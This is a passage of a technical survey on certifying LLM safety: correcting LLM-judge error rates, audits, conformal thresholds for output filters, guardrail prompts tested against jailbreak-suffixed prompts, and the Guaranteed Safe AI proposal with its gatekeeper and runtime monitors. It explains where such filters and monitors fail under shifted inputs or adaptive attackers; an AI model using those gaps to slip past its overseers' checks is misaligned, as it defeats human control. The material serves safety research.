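Some of what counts as judge error here may come from the judge's task. Mistral Large saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. If a model reasoned badly but picked the right letter, its answer would count as correct, and the judge would be counted as mistaken for rejecting the reasoning.

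Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and checking whether TPR − FPR differs between models. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for every model, but failing to find one does not show that doing so is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for this difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates made Gemma look 8.9 points worse than the other model when the two were almost equal.

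Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that remains when a tester carries error rates over from an old set of outputs to a new one. In the notation used here, it is

bias = [r × (TPR_new − TPR_old) + (1 − r) × (FPR_new − FPR_old)]/(TPR_old − FPR_old)

In the worked example, if the judge's false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, the estimated harmful-output rate rises by 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the limit itself. For a model at the limit, the estimate falls by 0.05 points if the judge's true-positive rate drops from 80% to 40%.

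A judge can treat every agent alike and still have different error rates for each, because agents produce different kinds of records. In an earlier analysis of web agents, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest records but only 18 to 48% among the longest. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

They then simulated four agents whose records differed in this way. Even when the average error rates were known exactly, the correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points for one agent and never put all four in the right order in 250 runs.

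Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote may not help. If the judge is right only 40% of the time on long records, a majority vote is right even less often. Different judges may also fail on the same cases, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs.

Ameur and colleagues correct for the judge's mistakes with a random audit of the outputs under test. They give each output a known probability, say 12%, of being labelled by a person, and multiply any difference between that label and the predicted one by 1/0.12, or about eight. This makes the estimate right on average, however poor the judge is. In the simulation with four agents, audits kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94 to 95% of the time.

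Measuring the judge's errors separately for each kind of record was less effective than a 12% audit. With 48 kinds of record, it left an average error of 7.7 points even after 4,800 hand labels, compared with about 2 points for the audit. These results come from simulations, and Ameur and colleagues have not yet tried the method with live judges. An audit also does not make rare harm easier to find. A 12% audit of 3,000 responses covers about 360, and if the model's rate of harmful responses is at a limit of 0.1%, the audit will include none of them 70% of the time.

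### When competent people disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about subjective matters such as safety, and that any bias in the human labels carries over into the result. Guarantees for filters that block harmful outputs have the same weakness if they depend on human labels.

To check their human review, Zhang and colleagues had two people read the same 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The defect rate is therefore 10% if both people must find a defect for it to count, and 20% if one is enough. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a genuine defect, so a second look could settle most of them.

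Two careful people can agree on what an explanation of how to pick a lock contains and still disagree about whether it is harmful, because they weigh its risks and uses differently. A harmful-output rate therefore depends on the scoring rule and the people who apply it, unlike the Eötvös ratio for titanium and platinum, which physicists assume has one value. If two instruments give incompatible results for that ratio, at least one is wrong. A judge's error rate measures only how often the judge departs from the labels those particular people gave. Collecting more labels from the same people gives a more precise estimate only of the harmful-output rate under their rule.

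A tester can find out how much reviewers' disagreements matter by reporting the result under several rules for counting a response as harmful. Suppose three reviewers each label 30,000 responses. All three call 8 responses harmful, at least two call 17 harmful, and at least one calls 41 harmful. At the 5% error rate, up to 20 harmful responses support the claim that the rate of harmful responses is below 0.1%, and 40 or more refute it. The claim is therefore supported if "harmful" requires a majority or unanimity, and refuted if one reviewer is enough. Any remaining dispute is about the definition, and more data of the same kind will not resolve it. If all three counts had been below 20, the disagreements would not have affected the verdict.

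The rules and reviewers, like the confidence bound, have to be chosen before the test. Adding reviewers can only raise the number of responses that at least one of them calls harmful, and can only lower the number that all of them call harmful. A developer who must pass under every rule therefore can't make the test easier to pass by adding reviewers. Even a system that passes under every rule may have produced harmful responses that no reviewer recognised, such as dangerous chemical instructions that only a specialist would notice.

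## Certified output filters when the inputs change

A model that gives too many harmful or wrong outputs may still be usable if a filter withholds most of them. A typical filter gives each output a risk score, often from a judge, and withholds the output if the score is above a threshold. Making the threshold stricter releases fewer bad outputs but withholds more good ones. Statistical methods can set the threshold from labelled data and certify a limit on the remaining error rate. The certificate depends on later outputs being like the labelled ones.

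### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customer questions and wants at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. People label 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and the company compares five thresholds. The counts are invented, and the bounds are one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds on the true error rate among released answers.

| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
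|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 7 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.3 | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.4 | 750 | 26 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 850 | 41 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 6.8% |

The 95% bound would support the threshold of 0.4 if the company had planned to test only that one. But the company tries five thresholds and wants the loosest one that passes, which makes it more likely that a bad threshold passes by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted probability of error, δ, by the number of thresholds. With δ = 5%, each threshold is tested at 1%, so a threshold passes only if its 99% bound is at or below the limit. The loosest threshold that passes is then 0.3, and the filter withholds 40% of the answers.

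The company can avoid this correction by fixing the order of the thresholds in advance. It starts with the strictest, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. This approves 0.4, so the filter withholds only 25%. The procedure is valid because the company cannot approve any threshold whose true error rate is above the limit without approving the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But an early failure ends the search. A very strict threshold that releases 50 answers, all right, has an upper bound of 5.8% on its error rate, so a company that started there would certify nothing.

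With either procedure, the true error rate of the chosen filter is at most the limit, α, with probability at least 1 − δ over random draws of the labelled data. The binomial calculation assumes that the labelled answers are drawn independently from the same distribution as the answers the filter will receive in use.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, gives a weaker guarantee. *CARE* (2026), a paper on summarising medical documents, restates their theorem. Applied to the company's filter, the method counts a loss of 1 when the filter releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it withholds the answer. It chooses the loosest threshold for which

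(wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled answers. In the example, even the threshold of 0.5 passes, since 42/1,001 is 4.2%. One reason is that this method divides by all the answers instead of only the released ones.

The proof first assumes that the company also has the label of the next answer, number n + 1. The company chooses the loosest threshold at which the share of all n + 1 answers that are both wrong and released is at most α. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability that it is wrong and released is at most α. The company does not actually have the last label, so it adds 1 to the count of wrong answers released, as if the next answer were one of them. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter filter never releases an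 answer that a looser one withholds, so the bound still holds. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) follows the same steps for a method that selects among several sampled responses.

The result holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn but, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, not necessarily for each one. Suppose a company has 999 labelled answers, a limit of 5%, a threshold it can adjust freely, and a model whose own error rate is well above the limit. The filter's true rate of wrong releases will be above 5% for about 48% of possible calibration sets, and above 6.2% for 5% of them. The excess is usually small, but a company that has to meet the limit with the filter it actually uses needs the other kind of guarantee.

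### The model's own error rate

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tried to certify filters that withhold low-confidence outputs from six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were picking out names in text, extracting data into fixed fields, and answering factual and multiple-choice questions. Eight datasets, up to six confidence-scoring methods, and risk limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20% gave 716 configurations. Each filter had to meet its limit with at least 90% probability.

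The simplest statistical bound certified 51 configurations, a bound that uses the variance of the errors certified 72, and a betting method certified 80, or 11%. Seventy-two of the betting method's 80 were for extracting data into fixed fields. The models made errors only about 3% of the time on that task, and Kotte acknowledges that its examples came from templates. The betting method certified only eight of the 628 configurations for the other three tasks, none at a limit of 10% or less.

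On new data from the same datasets, none of the 80 certified filters exceeded its limit. Over five random divisions of the data, 1 of 409 filters did, which is below the 10% that the guarantee allows.

A model's own error rate sets a minimum on how much any filter must withhold. Let μ be the share of outputs that the model gets wrong, and let w be the share that the filter withholds. The best possible filter withholds only wrong outputs, which leaves an error rate of (μ − w)/(1 − w) among the released ones. For this to be at most α,

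w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

The largest model had an error rate of 24% at picking out names in news stories, so a filter that limits the error rate among released outputs to 10% has to withhold at least 15.6% of the model's outputs. Five of the models had an average error rate of 80% on questions people typed into Google, and at that rate the filter has to withhold at least 78%.

This minimum does not by itself explain why so few filters were certified. With perfect confidence scores, a filter for the largest model could release 84% of the model's outputs on the news stories at the 10% limit, yet none of the methods certified one. Poor confidence scores are a large part of the problem. The best general score came from asking the model ten more times and counting how often it repeated its answer. This score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82% of the time on trivia questions, but only 60%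 of the time on science questions. A score based on token probabilities did so 49% of the time on science questions, which is no better than chance. If a score contains no information about errors, the released outputs have the same error rate at every threshold, and a filter can meet a limit below that rate only by withholding everything.

### From news stories to social media

Kotte also chose thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. Kotte applied filters calibrated on names in news stories to social media posts or Wikipedia, and filters calibrated on trivia questions to the Google questions. With a limit of 10%, the fixed threshold failed in 14 of 16 runs. In the other two, the filter released almost nothing. One 7-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 50% on the social media posts without a filter and 46% among the outputs the filter released.

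This shows that the thresholds did not carry over to the changed inputs, but it is poor evidence about certificates. According to Kotte's counts, none of the methods certified a filter for names or factual questions at a limit of 10%, even on the original data, so the thresholds in these runs probably never had a valid guarantee.

A smaller change can also break a limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the questions came from the same groups as before, but a larger share of them were hard. A single threshold exceeded its limit in 31 to 39% of trials. As an invented example, suppose 2% of released answers to easy questions are wrong, and 14% of those to hard ones. If 20% of the released answers are to hard questions, the overall error rate is 4.4%. If 70% are, it is 10.4%, although the model and the filter work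 as before on each kind of question.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each group protects against this kind of change. If the error rate is at or below the limit in every group, it is also at or below the limit for any mixture of them. In the same study, separate thresholds kept the error rate at or near the limit when the mixture changed, but the filter answered fewer questions. In one comparison, a filter with a single threshold answered 85% of the questions, while one with separate thresholds for each subject and difficulty level answered 48%. Separate thresholds also do not help if the questions within a group change.

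A developer who changes how a model runs may need to recalibrate its output filter, even if the inputs do not change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines cases in which the tasks stay the same but the procedure that produces the scores changes. The old and new scores are then no longer exchangeable.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* derives an upper bound on the expected share of outputs that are both wrong and released after the inputs change. The bound is α + d, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If α is 5% and d is 3%, the bound is 8%. Finding d requires data from the new distribution, and if the developer can label such data, recalibrating the filter is simpler.

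### Thresholds that move

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, changes the threshold after each output. For a filter that withholds outputs with high risk scores, the rule is

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (α − e)

where e is 1 if the filter has just released a wrong output and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a limit of 10% and γ = 0.01, each wrong release lowers the threshold by 0.009, and anything else raises it by 0.001. Over a long run, these steps balance when one output in ten is a wrong release. This is simple arithmetic and does not require exchangeability, though it fails if the threshold reaches the end of its range.

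However, the rule limits wrong releases as a share of all outputs, including those it withholds. Suppose a model is wrong half the time and its risk scores contain no information. The filter will then withhold about 80% of the outputs. Wrong releases will make up 10% of all outputs, as intended, but half of the answers users receive will be wrong.

Kotte reports that with adaptive thresholds, the error rate among released outputs also exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of the 16 transfers, for each of seven step sizes. These runs may not be a fair test. Kotte's filters use confidence scores, so the threshold should rise after an error, but the rule printed in the paper lowers it. The results suggest that the program may have lowered it too. In eight runs, the adaptive filter withheld at most 10% of the outputs even though 43 to 73% of the released ones were wrong. A rule that became stricter after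 each error would have withheld far more.

Kotte also tested a monitor that receives a correctness label for every output, including those it withholds. For each threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the error rate that remains valid even when checked frequently. It releases outputs only at thresholds where this bound is below the limit. In the 16 transfers, the monitor broke no limits, but only because it withheld everything. On easier data, it released 65% of one model's extracted fields at a limit of 10%. It released 97% of names in news stories at a limit of 40%. The bound describes only outputs that already have labels, so it cannot predict a sudden change. The monitor also needs a label for every output, and a company that could get those labels in time would have little need for a filter.

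### Certificates for harmful text

Two studies apply these methods to safety. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that checks a response as the model writes it. After each complete claim, a guardrail model (a language model trained to recognise unsafe text) estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. If the probability is too high, the system deletes the claim and the model writes another. One theorem gives an upper bound on the risk for a single setting of the system, and another divides δ among several settings to find those that meet a chosen limit.

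The tests used two Llama models and prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a similar collection, with added strings of text designed to get round the models' refusals. With a limit of 0.10, the average risk was below the limit in every setting tested. But "risk" here means the guardrail model's estimate. The system rewrites text that this model scores as risky, and the same model then scores the result, so a low score is weak evidence that a person would find the text harmless. The inequalities in the proof also limit only the average risk, although the theorems appear to guarantee a low risk for each response. An average of 0.10 allows one response in ten to be certainly harmful. The added strings targeted the language models, so the tests do not show how the system would fare against an attack designed for the whole system.

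Some judges answer only "block" or "allow", with no score on which a developer could set a threshold. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) choose between prompts for the judge instead. They set a limit on the share of attacks that the judge misses, generate 20 candidate prompts, and test each on labelled attacks that were not used to write the prompts. The Bonferroni correction divides δ = 10% equally among the 20 prompts, which leaves 0.5% for each. They then pick the passing prompt that allows the largest share of harmless requests.

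The correction matters most when data are scarce. One dataset had 149 attacks for this test. With a 10% limit on the miss rate, a prompt tested alone could miss up to nine attacks and still pass, but when 20 prompts are tested, each can miss at most five. The method certified no prompt in 4 of 12 settings.

Jawad and colleagues therefore developed a version that rewrites prompts in response to the test results. Ordinary bounds would no longer be valid, because the later prompts depend on the data that test them. The new version reveals only limited information about each result and makes the bounds stricter as it reveals more. It certified a prompt in all 12 settings. To check the guarantee, they divided one dataset at random 50 times. At a limit of 20%, the method certified a prompt in 49 cases, and all 49 met the limit on new data. At 30%, all 50 did. The average shares of missed attacks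 were 9% and 15%, so the method is cautious, and it can block more harmless requests as a result. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, tightening the limit from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless requests allowed from 86% to 58%.

All these checks used new examples from the same collections, so they tested the calculation where its assumptions hold. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the attacks, the users or the judge can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt. They also gave attackers up to 100 attempts at each of 30 attacks, and a prompt certified at 10% let through no more than two of the 30. This is encouraging, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for two failures in 30 is 19.5%, well above the certified 10%.

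### What a broken limit refutes

If a certified filter exceeds its error limit on new data, the theorem behind the certificate is still true. The theorem guarantees the limit if the new data are exchangeable with the old or, for the binomial methods, if both are independent draws from one distribution. The new data probably did not meet this condition. The developer's claim that the filter would keep errors below 10% in use is false, because it was a claim about those data.

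Chance is another possible explanation. A guarantee with δ = 10% allows one calibration in ten to produce a filter that breaks the limit, and a small sample of new outputs can have a high error rate by chance. A developer can test whether the new data resemble the calibration data by comparing the model's error rates without the filter. Kotte's largest model had an error rate of 24% on the news stories and 40% on the social media posts. This comparison used no threshold and is direct evidence that the two datasets differ.

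A filter can meet the limit on new data even if the premise was false, either because it withholds everything or because the new inputs happen to be easier. To find out whether a certificate still applies, someone has to keep labelling a random sample of released outputs. A large failure shows up quickly. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of five or more wrong outputs among the first ten labelled would be only 0.16%. But detecting a rise from 10% to 12% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 labelled outputs, and the inputs may change again while people are labelling them.

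## Proofs about a model of the world: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A filter's certificate can stop being valid when the inputs change. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that every safety claim based on tests alone has a similar weakness, because it depends on later inputs resembling the test inputs. They want developers of powerful AI systems to calculate as well as test, as bridge builders do. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They propose proving that an AI system is safe in a mathematical model of its surroundings. Such a proof can cover situations nobody has tested, but only if the model describes them correctly.

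### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. The certificate may be a proof that violations never occur or an upper limit on their probability.

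The specification "the car never causes a collision" requires a world model, because the effect of braking depends on the road and on other cars. Local robustness can be specified without one, because it concerns only images and labels.

The verifier can check the AI system's outputs without examining its inner workings. For instance, a neural network might drive a car while a small program blocks any command that it cannot prove safe. This approach requires no proof about the network's billions of weights, but the certificate depends even more on the world model.

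Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 2, a trained model generates causal models, and developers check that it gives enough weight to those that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. At level 4, someone proves that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

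An expert audit compares a world model with what experts believe, so someone still has to compare it with observations. Developers who have validated a world model with one AI system may also need to validate it again for the next. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, imagine a simulator that reproduces one driving program's crash rate almost perfectly. A new program occasionally makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If the simulator leaves out their confusion, it will underestimate the new program's crash rate, even though the earlier validation was sound.

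### A safe following distance

The same paper contains a small proof of the kind that Guaranteed Safe AI requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules are meant to ensure that a car following them never causes a crash. They can't prevent every crash, because a car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind.

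The worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is speeding up. Let the rear car have speed v and the front car speed w. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

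Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 and B = 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 31 metres and reaches 32 m/s. It needs another 128 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe gap is therefore

31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres

RSS also has a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too short. The rear car has one response time, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the car to stop in time, so there is no collision before the danger ends. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the proof covers the whole journey.

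If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres and the safe gap rises to 114 metres. In the worst case, a car that kept to 102.75 metres would hit the front car at 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. The proof still correctly shows that no collision can happen if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but this auxiliary assumption about its brakes is false.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A driver cannot know how well the car in front can brake. A higher B makes the assumption more likely to be true, but also makes the car keep further back. With no limit on B, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which in this example means a gap of 159 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that the car with the strongest brakes, such as a racing car, would then determine everyone's following distance. Shalev-Shwartz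 and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values.

### Errors in the derivation

The first version of the derivation mistakenly treated the rear car as driving at its highest speed for the whole response time, which made the gap too long by ½aρ², or 1 metre in this example. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, credits an engineer, Thusitha Parakrama, with finding the error. The later version has the right term.

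Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed another gap in the analysis. The formula compares only the places where the two vehicles stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose the front vehicle is a loaded lorry that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and the car behind brakes at 8 m/s². With the other figures unchanged, the formula gives −17.5 metres, which counts as zero. But the car gains 7.5 metres on the lorry before its better brakes take effect, so it will hit the lorry if it starts less than 7.5 metres behind.

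The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, but they omit this condition when they state the result. Koopman and colleagues give a second formula for the case where the front car does not brake harder.

A computer can check such conditions more reliably than a reader can. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof that cars following one another under RSS do not collide. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. The prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it cannot determine how hard real cars brake.

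### Fitting the limits to recorded driving

Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why the braking limits are hard to know. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity, but some on public roads probably can. The rear car may brake less strongly than expected if its brakes are hot, wet or worn, or if it is on a bend or going downhill. If a wet road halves both cars' braking rates in the example, the safe gap rises from 102.75 to 174.5 metres.

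A car programmed to assume an icy hill at all times would stay so far behind other cars that few people would want to use it. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits and proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right set. They warn that picking a "worst" value that is only probably the worst hides the uncertainty without removing it.

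Some researchers have tried to estimate the limits from recorded traffic. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, used three hours of data on more than 30,000 vehicles at two places on Los Angeles freeways. Elli used a search algorithm to look for the response time, acceleration and braking limits that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept in ordinary traffic. The distance also had to be at least as long as the gaps in safety-critical moments, which Elli defined as braking at 4 m/s² or harder. Those moments made up 0.15% of cases.

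The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds. Elli then replaced it with 0.5 seconds, an assumed value for an automated car. With the other figures from the earlier example, the safe gap is 148 metres for a response time of 1.92 seconds and 79 metres for 0.5 seconds.

A good fit is weak evidence for the braking assumption. It describes the gaps people choose, but the proof depends on how hard the front car could brake. Most cars in a few hours of traffic never make an emergency stop, so the data cannot show their maximum braking. Different combinations of the four values can also produce nearly the same distance, so a good fit does not establish that each value is right.

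*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) presents a similar method, also with data from Los Angeles, and lists as an advantage that it needs few recordings of collisions or near misses. That makes the method practical, but the proof concerns those rare moments. *SafeCast* (2025) estimates the limits from the recent movements of the vehicles on the scene, so they vary with the traffic and the road. This suits the paper's purpose of predicting where vehicles will go, but a proof needs a stricter limit, because a car that has braked gently so far may still be able to brake at 10 m/s².

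A track test of emergency stops would be better evidence. It could measure the strongest braking of common models on dry and wet roads, though it would still miss cars that their owners had modified.

### Cautious models and several models

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to be a conservative over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen in the real environment, and usually more. If no behaviour in the model leads to a collision, none in the real environment will either.

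RSS assumes that the driver in front may brake at any rate up to B at any moment, rather than trying to predict whether they will brake. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing the same for human behaviour in general, because a model of people that is both accurate and easy to understand may be impossible. The model would contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for each of them. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do, but it also rules out a greater number of useful actions.

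Developers may also be unsure which of several models is right. Suppose they have two models of traffic, one with B = 8 and one with B = 10, and give the first a probability of 95%. A gap of 114 metres is safe in both models, but a gap of 102.75 metres is safe only in the first, so for the smaller gap the developers can claim at most a 95% probability that the proof applies.

If nobody can give believable probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), the verifier can require safety in every model on the list, which also gives 114 metres. But neither model includes a front car that brakes at 12 m/s², which would require 121.5 metres.

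Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, this is 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if it is one in a million.

Even with the proof, somebody still has to measure ε by sampling. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent comparisons between the model and the world without a mismatch. The proof can make the sampling easier, because engineers can compare a car's braking with the model on every journey, whereas crashes are rare.

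### The objection from biology

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who were later co-authors on Dalrymple's paper, proposed that machines for making DNA should come with a proof that they cannot produce anything dangerous. Critics have used this example to argue that Guaranteed Safe AI is unrealistic.

Andrew Dickson first objects that biology has no complete set of rules from which to derive such a proof. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, a model would have to simulate the virus and the body together over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

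The model would also need a detailed description of the body's initial state. Dickson cites a Google project that spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a proof that a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objects that, even with a world model, someone would still have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying specific threats directly. He supports formal verification as one method among several. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for his comments on their paper.

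Omohundro replied that physicists already have laws covering everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. This does not answer the objection about biology, because knowing the laws of physics is not enough to calculate what they imply for a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

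His other reply, that people should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify whatever already exists, is a better argument. The following-distance proof needs two speeds, a gap and four limits. It does not need a description of every part of the car in front, because it covers every way that car could brake within the limit. Incomplete initial conditions therefore do not always prevent a proof, but they are a more serious problem when nobody knows a useful limit. For an unfamiliar DNA sequence, the only safe assumption may be that it is dangerous, and a machine built on that assumption would not make any unfamiliar sequence.

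The paper makes both a weak and a strong claim about DNA, although other proponents say that the critics attack a stronger claim than the paper makes. The weak claim is that a machine provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Developers could work towards this by checking each order against a fixed list of sequences, which requires no model of the human body. The proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

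The strong claim, which appears in a list of possible applications, is that an AI system could verify that the risk of any harmful use of a sequence stays below a set limit. Verifying this would require a model of how molecular structure causes disease, and Dickson's objection applies fully to such a model.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. This is true, and it is an advantage, because outsiders can look for a car that brakes at 10 m/s² only if someone has written down the limit of 8 m/s². The second is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier's model has to be right about every plan it might approve, not just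 the one plan that a planner carries out.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that moving the problem helps, but that depends on whether the new question is easier to answer than the old one. RSS replaces the question of how often a car will run into others with questions about braking and response times, which engineers can measure on a test track. For a chatbot's advice, the world model would have to include the people who read the advice and what they do next, so the new question may be harder than the old one.

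### A narrow case for driverless cars

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an online essay, defends the approach only for driving. Developers would start from verified basic software and measure how often the sensors fail. A neural network could then drive the car while a simpler, verified program enforced RSS.

The essay claims that, if everyone obeys the law and nothing freakish happens, such cars will cause accidents only when their sensors are wrong. The braking example contradicts this, because the sensors work and the rear car follows the rules, but it still hits a front car that brakes at 10 m/s². A front driver who brakes that hard to avoid a child has done nothing wrong, and blaming that driver for the crash would make the claim true by definition, as Le Roy did with free fall.

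A reader of the essay made the same kind of objection about slippery roads, where a car may need more distance to stop than it calculates. The reader also mistakenly complained that the RSS rules do not mention pedestrians. RSS has a rule about areas with limited visibility, and the 2017 paper discusses pedestrians. The reader then objected that the paper assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, which is a more serious criticism because a small child may not.

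Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would have to recognise every kind of situation its model leaves out. He suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. The essay's author agreed and changed the title.

### Checking the model during use

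Some assumptions can be checked while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that detect signs that the world model is wrong and then switch control to a backup system. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. The backup would have a more limited specification than the main system and depend on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

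Engineers can derive such a monitor from the model they used in the proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses monitors of this kind to measure how well a simulation agrees with the formal model of RSS, and corrects the model using any counterexamples. Angelo Ferrando and colleagues have developed a similar approach for autonomous systems, in which they use one description of the surroundings both for the proof and to detect when the real surroundings depart from it.

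A monitor helps most when it detects the mismatch before danger arises. If a car detects a wet road, it can increase its gap from 102.75 to 174.5 metres before anyone brakes. It has much less time if the front car suddenly brakes at 10 m/s², because the gap is already 11.25 metres too short.

The car may still avoid a crash, because the other assumptions are cautious. It will stop in time if it brakes at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, or if it was not accelerating when the car in front began to brake.

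A monitor can also miss a mismatch that its sensors do not register. If it compares only speeds and distances, it may not detect ice until the car starts to brake. A long period without alarms is therefore evidence only about the assumptions that the monitor can check. A car that takes a reading every tenth of a second collects 3 million in about 83 hours, but readings so close together are far from independent, so they do not support an ε of one in a million.

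Another safeguard is to approve a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This reduces n in the formula (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safe operation is 37% for 1,000 steps but 99% for 10. Shorter approvals also leave less time for the surroundings to change, but they do not protect against harm that appears only after the approval ends.

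### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, funds a programme to develop these methods. The programme's original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks its outputs first.

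In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says why the plan changed. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The thesis does not explain the connection, but general-purpose models that can already write proofs would reduce the need for specialised ones. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example through more secure software and infrastructure.

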